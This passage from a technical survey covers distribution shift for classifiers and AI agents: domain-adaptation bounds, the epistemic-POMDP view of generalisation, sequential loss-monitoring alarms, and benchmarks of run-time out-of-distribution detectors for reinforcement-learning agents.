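The distance depends on the accuracy of a domain classifier, the model that tries to tell training cases from test cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues show that if the best classifier of the right type has an average error of e, the distance is 2(1 − 2e), so an accuracy of 65% corresponds to a distance of 0.6. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes of rules, so testers train an approximate one. If it misses the best way to separate the two sets, the estimated distance is too small and the ceiling may not hold.

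A tester also has only a sample of cases from each domain, so the full theorem adds 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/α))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled cases from each domain and α is the chance that the bound fails. The capacity v, known as the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For linear rules with nine features, v is 10. With 10,000 cases from each domain and α = 5%, the correction is about 57 percentage points, which is more than the rest of the bound in the example. With a million cases, it is about 7 points. A large language model has far greater capacity than a linear rule, so the theorem gives no usable number for one and is more useful for showing which quantities matter.

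### Identical inputs, opposite answers

Computing λ requires the error rates of rules on the test cases, which can't be measured without correct answers. A tester who has those answers can measure the test error directly and doesn't need the bound. People who use the bound therefore usually assume that λ is small, because they expect that some single rule would work in both domains. This is plausible when training requests concern shoes and test requests concern furniture, but less plausible when the same input can call for a different response in testing than in training.

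For example, suppose two shops show the same pages for the same requests, with the same frequencies. Each page has a left button and a right button. In the training shop, left accepts the product and right rejects it, and in the test shop this is reversed. A rule that always chose correctly in training now chooses wrongly on every page. The inputs have the same distribution in both shops, so every distance between the two input distributions is zero. Any rule that is right on a share p of training pages is right on 1 − p of test pages, so its two error rates add up to 1, and λ is 1. For the rule that was always correct in training, the bound adds a training error of 0, a distance of 0 and a λ of 100%. This bound is correct, but the entire loss is in λ, which the tester couldn't measure. Researchers can cause a similar failure deliberately by training a model to follow a different policy when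 a small cue appears.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that it isn't enough to rule out concept shifts, like the one between the two shops, by assuming that the correct answer for each input never changes. Its example uses points on a line, which we can treat as prices. The training shop sells 1,000 products at even prices in cents, from $0.02 to $20.00, and the right decision is to reject them all. The test shop sells 1,000 products at odd prices, from $0.01 to $19.99, and the right decision is to accept them all. No price occurs in both shops, so the correct answer for a given price never changes.

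Now suppose the model can only learn rules of the form "accept everything cheaper than t". The share of products in any given price range differs between the shops by at most one in 1,000, so the distance d is at most 0.002. The rule makes no errors in training only if t is two cents or less, and it then wrongly rejects at least 999 of the 1,000 products in the test shop.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues generalise this into two theorems about learning without any test labels. Even if the correct answers never change, neither a small distance nor a small λ guarantees success on its own. In either case, for every learning algorithm and any amount of data, there is some problem on which the algorithm has at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or more. A small distance and a small λ together are enough. These are worst-case results. Real shops don't separate good products from bad ones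 by odd and even prices, and the theorems don't show how often relying on a small distance fails in practice.

### Small differences over many steps

The bound for classifiers treats every case separately, but an agent's early steps affect its later ones. A similar bound for agents compares how two environments respond to each action. Suppose an agent uses the same policy in both environments, and that after any given history and action, the probabilities of the next observation differ by at most r in total variation (the largest gap in probability for any set of outcomes). Then over T steps, the agent's chances of success in the two environments differ by at most T × r.

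To derive this, imagine running the agent in both environments side by side, with the random draws linked so that the two runs match as often as possible:

1. Both runs start with the same request and the same first page.
2. While the two histories are identical, the policy gives the same probabilities to every action, so a shared random draw produces the same action in both runs.
3. It is always possible to link two distributions that differ by r in total variation so that their draws match with probability 1 − r. At each step, the next observations therefore differ with probability at most r.
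4. The chance that the runs separate at some point in T steps is at most 1 − (1 − r)^T, which is never more than T × r.
5. If the runs never separate, both succeed or both fail. The two success rates can therefore differ by no more than the chance of separation.

With r = 0.01 and 30 steps, the success rates differ by at most 0.30, so an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks in the training environment would succeed on at least 50% in the new one. At 100 steps, T × r reaches 1, which allows any success rate. The exact expression in step 4 gives slightly tighter limits of 0.26 at 30 steps and 0.63 at 100, but at 100 steps the agent's new success rate could still be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

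The bound can't be much tighter without information about the agent. Suppose the new shop is identical to the old one, except that each page has a 1% chance of failing to load, which never happened in training. An agent that always succeeded before, but gives up at the first failed page, would succeed on 74% of 30-step tasks. That 26-point drop is the largest the exact expression allows. An agent that reloads the page would lose almost nothing, even though the environments differ by the same amount.

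The derivation also assumes that:

- Requests and first pages come from the same distribution in both environments. If they don't, the tester has to add the total variation between them.
- The harness and the policy stay the same.
- The same trajectory earns the same score in both environments.
- The limit r holds after every history the agent could reach, and not just on average.

This last condition is hard to check, because the tester would need many samples of what happens after the same history. Total variation also counts harmless changes. If the new shop shows "USD" where the old one showed "$", no page matches its counterpart exactly, so r is 1 and the bound is useless from the first step. The tester could compare simplified features of the pages, but would then have to assume that the policy responds only to those features.

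### When the best training policy is the wrong one

An agent can do badly on new tasks even when they come from the same distribution as the training tasks, just as a classifier can if it has seen too few examples. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that reinforcement learning has an additional problem, because the policy that scores best on a finite set of training tasks may be a poor choice for new ones.

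The first example is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. After enough practice in the training zoos, it reads their maps perfectly, so the map is the better strategy there. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through windows is better by 15 percentage points, but training rewarded the robot for switching to maps.

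Their second example is a game in which the agent labels pictures of clothes. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. On the training images, the best policy is to give the correct label immediately. On a new image, such a policy may give a wrong label and then repeat it, because the image hasn't changed. Suppose the agent should be 60% confident in "shirt" and 40% confident in "coat", and the game stops after 20 guesses. Always guessing "shirt" loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average, while guessing "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.4. If the agent can't remember its earlier guesses, the best it can do is choose at random with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, which loses about one point on average. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on a version of this game. It did as well in training as two variants that changed their guesses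 after a mistake, but worse than both on new images.

The general argument uses two standard models of decision-making. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent's current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), some of that information is hidden. Many possible environments fit the training tasks but differ on other tasks. An agent facing a new task doesn't know which of these environments it is in, so it faces a POMDP even if it can see the full state of the task. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP because the hidden information is what training left uncertain.

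If D is the training evidence, M is a possible environment and J_M(π) is the expected score of policy π in M, the best policy for new tasks maximises

E[J_M(π) | D],

the average score over all environments consistent with the training evidence, weighted by how probable each one is. Standard reinforcement learning instead finds the best policy for one environment, the one made up of the training tasks. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can be arbitrarily worse. They also prove that the best policy for new tasks may take actions that are not the best choice in any single possible environment. Looking through the zoo's windows could be one, since in each possible zoo some reading of the map leads straight to the otters. Adding a fixed amount of randomness to the policy doesn't solve the problem in general, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent should be about each task.

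To approximate the better policy, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them. They tested this on four video games with 200 training levels each. The combined policy scored clearly higher on new levels than a standard method in three games and about the same in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard method's score on new levels fell during training until it was below the untrained policy's.

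These were small networks playing simple games. A language-model agent keeps its earlier attempts in its context, so it can change its approach after a mistake. But if the first attempt nearly always works in training, training does little to teach it what to do when that attempt fails. The shorter attempts that reinforcement learning produces in WebShop could have this drawback, although the argument doesn't establish that they do. A distance of zero between the training and test distributions doesn't guarantee good performance on new tasks, which also depends on the number and variety of training tasks.

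### Estimating performance without labels

Without further assumptions, a tester who skips the distances and uses only the model's own outputs cannot estimate the success rate on the new tasks. This follows from the same reasoning that Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use in their proofs. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 unlabelled test questions, and its answers could be all correct or all incorrect. The training data, the test questions and the model's outputs are the same in both cases, so any estimation method gives the same figure in both. A figure of 50% is off by 50 points in each case, and any other figure is off by more than 50 points in one of them.

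Every estimate without labels therefore depends on an assumption that excludes one of these worlds. For example, a tester can assume that the correct answers haven't changed and that the training data cover every kind of test input, then reweight the training results to match the mix of test inputs. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of shoe requests and 20% of furniture requests. If the training set is 90% shoes and 10% furniture, its overall error is 3.8%. If the test set is 10% shoes and 90% furniture, the reweighted estimate is 18.2%.

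Reweighting fails when the test set contains something that never occurred in training, because there is no training result to give more weight to. It also fails if the correct answers have changed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two problems that have the same training data and test inputs but different correct answers for the test cases. Retraining on reweighted data reduces the test error from 100% to nearly zero in one problem and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. Which problem the learner faces cannot be determined from the training data and test inputs it receives.

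**Thresholded confidence** assumes instead that the share of cases above a certain confidence level will keep matching the model's accuracy. The tester takes labelled cases that resemble the training data and finds a confidence level that the model exceeds as often as it is right. If the model is right on 80% of these cases, the tester might find that its confidence is above 0.7 on 80% of them. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 55% of the unlabelled test cases, the estimated accuracy is 55%. This estimate is correct only if the test cases contain as many mistakes above the threshold as correct answers below it. In the shop with swapped buttons, the model is as confident as before, so the estimate stays at 100% while the true accuracy is zero. For an agent, the tester also has to decide what confidence means over a whole trajectory, since an agent can be sure of every click and still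 misunderstand the request.

**Agreement between models** gives some information without extra assumptions. If each question has one correct answer and two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Two models that disagree on 30% of the test cases therefore have an average error of at least 15%, though it could be much higher.

To estimate error from disagreement, the tester has to assume that the models' votes are calibrated, meaning that an answer which 80% of the models give is right 80% of the time. Suppose 80% of the models answer yes and 20% answer no. Two models drawn at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A single random model is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32%. The disagreement rate, which the tester can measure without labels, then equals the average error. But checking the calibration requires labels, and models trained on the same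 data may be wrong in the same way on new cases. Two agents can also take different routes or buy different products and both succeed, so even the 15% minimum may not apply to agents.

### Alarms for a measured rise in loss

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid these assumptions by using labels. They measure the model's loss on test cases once the correct answers become known, and raise an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the loss has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. For an agent, the loss could be 1 for a failed task and 0 for a successful one, or 1 minus the WebShop reward. The method works for any loss with fixed limits and proceeds as follows:

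1. Use labelled cases from the training distribution, which the model didn't train on, to compute an upper confidence bound U on the normal loss.
2. After each new test case with a known outcome, compute a lower confidence bound L_t on the average test loss so far.
3. Raise the alarm if L_t is greater than U plus the tolerance.

Suppose an agent fails on 20% of tasks like those in training, the allowance for sampling error is 2.5 percentage points, and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm goes off when the lower bound on the test failure rate rises above 27.5%. Rewording every request wouldn't trigger the alarm unless the agent also started to fail more often.

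The operator chooses a level δ, and the chance that this method ever raises a false alarm is at most δ, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the true average loss has never exceeded the normal loss plus the tolerance. Ordinary confidence bounds don't provide this guarantee, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas kept recomputing an ordinary bound with a nominal error rate of 10% as simulated data arrived, and soon more than 10% of runs had raised a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction prevents these excess false alarms but delays real alarms, because it ignores how similar successive checks are.

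Treating the test as a series of bets is one way to get a bound that stays valid under continuous checking. Suppose the operator wants an alarm if an agent's failure rate rises above 25%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets before each task that the agent will fail. A failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1.75, and a success multiplies it by 0.75. If the true failure rate is 25%, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.75 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. An alarm set at $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if the operator checks after every task.

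If the failure rate is 50%, the gambler typically reaches $20 after about 22 tasks. If it is 30%, it takes about 470 tasks, even with the best choice of stakes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a general version of this result for a related method, in which the expected delay shrinks as the rise in loss grows.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on image classifiers. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and fed it digits distorted in various ways, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. In a second test, on photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently triggered the alarm.

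This method requires known outcomes for at least some test cases, though the outcomes can arrive late. A simulated shop provides them automatically, but on a live site somebody has to check whether the agent bought the right thing. The method also can't prevent the failures it counts. And the guarantee assumes that cases are independent, which may not hold if several tasks share an account and an early mistake affects later ones.

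A long record of success can also delay the alarm, because L_t applies to the average loss since monitoring began. If an agent fails on 20% of its first 1,000 tasks and on 50% after that, its overall failure rate takes another 200 tasks to reach 25%. To react faster, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This replaces the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm with a weaker guarantee that the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps.

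### Using fewer labels

Recent methods aim to reduce the number of labels needed or the delay. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model. Suppose a language model judges 1,500 tasks that people haven't checked and estimates that an agent failed on 20% of them. People check another 100 tasks and find that the agent failed on 26%, while the model's estimate for the same 100 is 18%. The model's estimate is 8 percentage points too low on these tasks, so adding 8 points to the original 20% gives a corrected estimate of 28%.

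The correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the judge is, so the limit on false alarms still holds. A good judge makes the estimate less noisy, so the alarm comes sooner. The correction requires the checked tasks to come from the same distribution as the unchecked ones. If people check only the purchases that are easy to verify, the correction may be wrong for the rest.

The gains in the experiments were modest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled questions at each time step. They began adding questions that the model couldn't answer at step 200, and its average loss passed the permitted level at step 280. The method that used only true labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and the new method at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the average alarm came at about step 450, still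 170 steps after the loss passed the permitted level. The false-alarm limit was a generous 25%, and a stricter limit would make these delays longer.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues also ran a 2025 monitor that uses no true labels, testing it on images with increasing noise. The loss passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the method with only true labels at about step 800. The label-free monitor raised no alarm in the period they studied. They point out that label-free monitors also need assumptions about the quality of the model's own predictions, which are hard to verify.

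### Adapting to mild shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor meant to adapt to mild shifts, raise an alarm for severe ones and help identify the cause. It still needs the correct answer for each case. The monitor scores how unusual each case is, for example by the size of the model's error, and ranks that score among the scores of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor simulates a bet that some ranks will be more common than others, and raises an alarm when the initial stake has multiplied by c. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c.

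A second gambler bets only on changes in the inputs. Once this gambler has won enough, the monitor starts estimating how much more common each kind of input has become and reweights the earlier cases to match. If the first gambler still wins after that, the shift is too extreme to adjust for. If the first gambler wins while the second doesn't, the likely cause is a concept shift.

In one experiment on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues made a harmless change to the mix of patients after 500 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time. A standard betting test raised an alarm anyway, but the adaptive version didn't.

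They also introduced harmful concept shifts in three datasets and compared the adaptive version with the loss-tracking methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The table shows the average number of cases between the shift and the alarm. In the first two columns, the chance of ever having a false alarm is limited to 1%. In the last two, false alarms only have to be 20,000 cases apart on average.

| Dataset | Betting on ranks, strict | Tracking loss, strict | Betting on ranks, relaxed | Tracking loss, relaxed |
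|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Betting on ranks was three to five times faster under the strict limit, but under the relaxed limit it was clearly faster on only one dataset. Loss tracking tests for a rise in average loss, while WATCH bets on both unusually large and unusually small errors, so a change that made the model more accurate could also trigger WATCH. An operator who wants alarms only for harmful shifts would have to check whether the errors grew or shrank.

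WATCH's false-alarm guarantee could apply to an agent's results over a series of separate tasks, but it doesn't automatically apply to the steps within a single task. The paper's first four versions left a necessary condition out of the central theorem. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. The added condition allows each new case to depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Independent tasks meet this condition, but successive pages in one trajectory generally don't, because searching and then clicking leads somewhere different from clicking and then searching.

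## Detectors that watch an agent while it runs: benchmark experiments

A run-time detector, also called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, scores how unusual each step of an agent's run looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Unlike the monitors that track measured loss, these detectors don't need data on whether the agent succeeded, so they could in principle warn before a task fails. The standard test agents are small neural networks that control simulated machines. The observation, or state, that they receive is usually a short list of numbers such as position and speed.

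### Four signals

**Disagreement between value networks.** A value network predicts the total reward that an agent will collect from its current state onwards. The developer trains several separately, forming an ensemble, and the detector measures how much their predictions vary. For example, five networks might value a familiar state at 195, 198, 200, 202 and 205, a standard deviation of about 3. In a state that the agent rarely visited in training, they might predict 90, 120, 180, 200 and 260, a standard deviation of 60. Their predictions are similar in familiar states because all five networks were trained to fit the same data, but nothing forces the predictions to match elsewhere. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), an early comparison of three uncertainty methods, found that ensembles were the best at detecting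 altered physics and corrupted images.

**Prediction error of a dynamics model.** The usual benchmark for this approach is PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), which Haider and colleagues published in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Record normal runs, and train several networks to predict the next state from the current state and the action. Each network outputs a probability distribution.
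2. During a new run, draw several guesses from each network at every step.
3. Score the step by the squared distance between the actual next state and the closest guess, min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ‖².

Using the closest guess keeps the score low when an action can have several normal outcomes.

**Time-series features.** *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) introduced DEXTER, which analyzes the last ten steps together. For each number in the state, DEXTER computes many statistics over that window, including the number of peaks, the median and the correlation between successive values, and passes them to an isolation forest. This algorithm splits the training data at random values until each point is alone. Unusual points tend to need fewer splits, so fewer splits give a higher anomaly score. DEXTER then averages the scores across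 the numbers in the state.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, train five conditional variational autoencoders to model transitions between states. Given the current state, each autoencoder encodes and then reconstructs the next state, accurately for common transitions and poorly for rare ones. The researchers set a threshold so that only a small fraction δ of the reconstruction errors from normal runs, such as 5%, fall below it. An alarm goes off when all five autoencoders' errors reach the threshold. The researchers state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ, or 95% in this example.

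This guarantee is weak. The threshold is based only on errors from the training environment, which don't determine how large errors will be after a shift. If errors after a shift are at least as large as normal ones, a single autoencoder will flag at least 95% of shifted steps, but it will also flag about 95% of normal steps. Requiring all five to exceed the threshold lowers both rates. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. Their results table reports only a threshold-independent measure, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would get at the guaranteed setting.

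### Nine faults in a moon lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. The state has eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and the agent has four possible actions. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs of one trained policy and tested them on nine faults, with 20 runs per fault. A run lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166.

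They added five of the faults by editing recordings of normal flights. These included random noise in the readings, readings that drop to zero, and readings that arrive up to ten steps late. They introduced the other four while the lander was flying, because faults such as a stuck engine change where the lander goes next.

The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random faulty step a higher score than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many detectors' scores drift upwards during a run even when nothing is wrong, so comparing the steps after a fault with the steps before it can inflate AUROC. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each faulty step with the same-numbered step in a normal run that started identically. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an AUROC of 0.90 in the before-and-after comparison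 and 0.54 in the matched one.

The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. "Normal steps flagged" is the share of normal steps that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay is the average number of steps before the detector raises an alarm at its own preset threshold, recorded as 334 if it never does. The density detector scores a state by how rare similar states were in normal runs. The window-statistics detector is a simpler method related to DEXTER.

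| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| All readings jump to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Late readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Stuck engine control | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
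| Movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Movements scaled up for one action only | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

Four of the five edited recordings were easy to detect. The fifth, late readings, was hard because each reading is a normal state from an earlier moment. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful warning. PEDM had the best average AUROC across the nine faults, 0.874, but also the longest average delay of the eight detectors, 272 steps. It had the highest threshold, equal to the largest score in a set of normal data, so its scores after a fault were often higher than normal but still too low to raise an alarm.

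The strength of the fault also affected the results. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when Mittag and colleagues multiplied the lander's movements by 1.15, and 0.93 when they multiplied them by 2.2.

The way the benchmark labels steps may partly explain the score for the fault that affects only one action. This fault acts only when the policy fires the main engine, but the benchmark labels every step after step 166 as faulty. If the policy fires the main engine on 30% of steps and the others look normal, even a perfect detector of the altered movements would have an AUROC of only 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, close to PEDM's 0.636.

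### Six environments and ten policies

One policy in one game is a narrow basis for ranking detectors. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six environments, including three with simulated walking or running robots and one simple video game. They trained ten policies per environment and chose the strength of each fault before running any detector.

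Their new detector, ACTI, compares how probable a transition is forwards with how probable it would be in reverse. It had the highest average AUROC at 0.958, followed by two of its own variants. PEDM scored 0.917 and DEXTER 0.905. But a version that used only the forward probability did just as well on AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so the researchers recommend that simpler version. At each step it does the following:

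1. Compute −log q(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), where q is the learned probability of the next state given the current state and action.
2. Measure how far this is from its normal average at that step number, in standard deviations.
3. Average the result over the last 20 steps.

Averaging over 20 steps accounted for most of the measured improvement. At medium fault strength, it raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The 0.040 gain is about as large as ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, which scores each step separately. Using the action as an input added only 0.010, although it appeared to add 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and before-and-after scoring.

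The researchers also tested the before-and-after comparison on runs with no fault, by labelling everything after the point where the fault usually starts as faulty. Eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, still appeared to detect a fault. Published AUROCs that rely on this comparison may therefore be too high.

The 0.958 average covers only four faults: noise, missing readings, a jump in all readings, and a stuck control. These were the only faults whose strength the researchers could control in all six environments, and the first three had been almost perfectly detectable in the original LunarLander test. Late readings remained hard to detect, with ACTI's AUROC at about 0.68 in the two environments where that fault qualified.

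Detectors' AUROC scores also vary between benchmarks that use the same game, so a score on one set of faults is a poor guide to performance on another. On LunarLander, PEDM scored 0.874 in the first study by Mittag and colleagues and 0.885 in the second, but only 0.648 in the tests by Prashant and colleagues, who changed gravity and wind or disturbed the actions at random.

### Noise that is correlated over time

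Older benchmarks mostly added fresh random noise at each step, or made a constant change such as stronger gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that real faults often persist and vary gradually. Dirt on a robot's camera, for example, causes a series of related errors. To imitate this, they generate noise with

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is a new random value and φ controls how much of the previous error carries over. At φ = 0.95, the noise wanders slowly instead of jumping about. In their experiments, the agent trains with independent noise. At a random point in each test run, the noise becomes correlated but keeps the same magnitude.

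Their simplest environment shows why a detector based on prediction error can miss this change. The observation is only noise. Because the training noise is independent, a model can do no better than always predict the average, so its error is the size of the next noise value. The correlated noise has the same magnitude, so the errors are as large as before and do not reveal the change. PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 when each value depended on the previous one and 0.50 when it depended on the value two steps earlier. DEXTER, whose statistics include correlations between successive values, scored 0.89 and 0.83.

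In control tasks with correlated noise in the observations, PEDM averaged 0.59, and DEXTER beat it in 17 of 18 settings. Nasvytis and colleagues say existing detectors are weak here because a slowly changing disturbance may barely affect any single transition, and most alarm rules evaluate each step separately instead of accumulating weak evidence. PEDM did better on a simulated robot arm, scoring between 0.81 and 0.87 when each noise value depended on the previous one.

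DEXTER lost its advantage on severe faults without this kind of noise. The researchers also tested both detectors on an older set of disturbances in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. On the severe versions, PEDM scored 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER scored 0.55 to 0.71. On the mild ones, PEDM scored 0.59 to 0.82 and DEXTER scored 0.72 to 0.76. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two, since PEDM responds quickly to large disturbances and DEXTER can detect small persistent ones.

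Simple statistics may be enough to detect many benchmark faults. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, use only the average over a run and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. They report accuracy about five percentage points higher than strong existing detectors, with roughly 1/600 of the computation. They conclude that many different faults affect a few basic statistics. The result could also mean that the standard benchmarks contain too few subtle faults.

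### Unfamiliar states or changed dynamics

Researchers disagree about what a detector should count as out of distribution. Some think it should flag states the agent rarely met in training, even if the environment hasn't changed. For example, a lander's policy may do badly when the lander falls unusually fast under normal gravity. Others think a detector should flag changes in the environment's dynamics, such as weaker gravity, even when every state looks familiar.

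Which detector looks best depends on whether distribution shift is defined as unfamiliar states or changed dynamics. Prashant and colleagues argue that disagreement between value networks can reveal unfamiliar states but may miss changed dynamics, because the networks learned only from what followed each state in training. They argue that PEDM and DEXTER, in contrast, may miss unfamiliar states when the dynamics are unchanged. For example, a fast fall can follow the learned physics exactly, and its prediction error may then be low.

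Their own definition covers both cases by comparing each new state with the one they would expect from the training environment. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, their detector had an AUROC of 0.94 for unfamiliar states and 0.81 for changed dynamics. UBOOD, an older detector based on uncertainty about value, scored 0.88 for unfamiliar states but only 0.38 when the researchers changed the strength of the robot's motors. A score below 0.5 means it tended to rate the altered robot as more normal than the unaltered one.

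The definition by Prashant and colleagues is still open to dispute. It counts a step as normal when the next state exactly matches the dynamics model's prediction, even if the value networks give conflicting estimates of the reward that will follow. Prashant and colleagues attribute the conflict to uncertainty about states further ahead, and note that the agent may be about to reach an unfamiliar state. An operator might want the alarm at that point, while there is still time to intervene.

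### Changes the agent never encounters

Run-time detectors can only score what the agent encounters. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) point out in *GalilAI* that an agent can miss a change if its policy never leads it to the part of the environment that changed. For example, if a shop alters its product-detail pages, an agent that always buys without opening them produces the same trajectories as before.

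An agent can also misinterpret the effects of a change. Sontakke and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in various crosswinds. When an engine fails, the agent might attribute the aircraft's behaviour to a strong wind and send more fuel to the engines, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might instead turn the aircraft from side to side, notice the poor response and suspect the engine.

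GalilAI makes an agent carry out similar experiments. Suppose a robot that trained on cubes of different weights fails to lift a new one. The cube may be heavy, or one of the robot's motors may be broken. The method works as follows:

1. Select the training environments that look most like the new one, in this case those with heavy cubes.
2. Search for a sequence of actions whose results divide the selected environments and the new one into two clearly separate groups.
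3. If the new environment is alone in its group, conclude that something has changed that was constant during training, such as the condition of the motor.

A cube that is only heavy should behave like the other heavy cubes, so the experiment wouldn't set it apart. Sontakke and colleagues report that GalilAI clearly outperformed a baseline that compares learned models of the environments.

Experiments like these take time, and an agent testing the buttons of a live shop might place an order. The agent may also not need to look for every possible change, since a change it never encounters doesn't affect its current task. Such a change matters when a later task sends the agent to that part of the environment, and the absence of earlier alarms gives no reason to expect success there.

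### False alarms over a whole run

As with any repeated check, false alarms accumulate over a run. At a rate of 1% per independent step, the share of normal 100-step runs with at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In their second study, Mittag and colleagues set thresholds so that about 5% of normal steps raised an alarm. If false alarms were independent across steps, more than 99% of normal 100-step runs would include at least one, and their runs lasted up to 500 or 1,000 steps. PEDM's average detection delay at this threshold was 12.5 steps, compared with 272 in the first study. The faults and environments also differed between the studies, but much of the improvement probably came from the lower threshold.

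To keep false alarms to 5% of 100-step runs, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step, or one in 2,000 normal steps, if steps are independent. Estimating a rate this low requires many thousands of normal steps. The stricter threshold would also delay real alarms.

Steps in a real run aren't independent, and a detector that averages over 20 steps tends to raise several false alarms in a row, so fewer runs are affected than if the alarms were independent. If false alarms always came in blocks of 20, a rate of 1% per step would mean one block every 2,000 steps, and about 5% of 100-step runs would contain one. The same rate per step can give very different rates per run, so the operator has to measure the rate per run on complete normal runs.

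DEXTER+C, an extension of DEXTER, sets its threshold in this way. It keeps a running total,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + A_t − Ā),

where A_t is the current DEXTER score and Ā is the normal average. A few slightly high scores in succession can therefore raise an alarm even if none of them is remarkable alone. Nasvytis and colleagues record the highest total in each of a set of normal runs and choose a threshold that only 1% of these values exceed. But in their published algorithm, the total can fall below zero during this calibration, while in actual use it resets to zero. In use, it can therefore climb higher than it did during calibration. If scores vary randomly around their average, the true false-alarm rate would be about 2% of runs instead of 1%.

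Even a low false-alarm rate per run can produce mostly false alarms if real shifts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve a shift, and a detector catches 95 of them. If it raises an alarm in 63% of the 9,900 normal runs, it produces about 6,200 false alarms, and only 1.5% of its alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per run, it produces 99 false alarms, and about half of its alarms are real.

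### Whether detection scores track lost reward

An operator mainly wants to know whether a high detector score means the agent is about to do worse. The detector tables in *OOD-RL-Bench* don't show this, because they report how well each detector separates faulty steps from normal ones but not how much reward the agent loses to each fault. The researchers made five of the faults by corrupting the readings in recordings of finished flights, so the policy never reacted to these faults and lost no reward. These five include all four faults that detectors caught almost perfectly.

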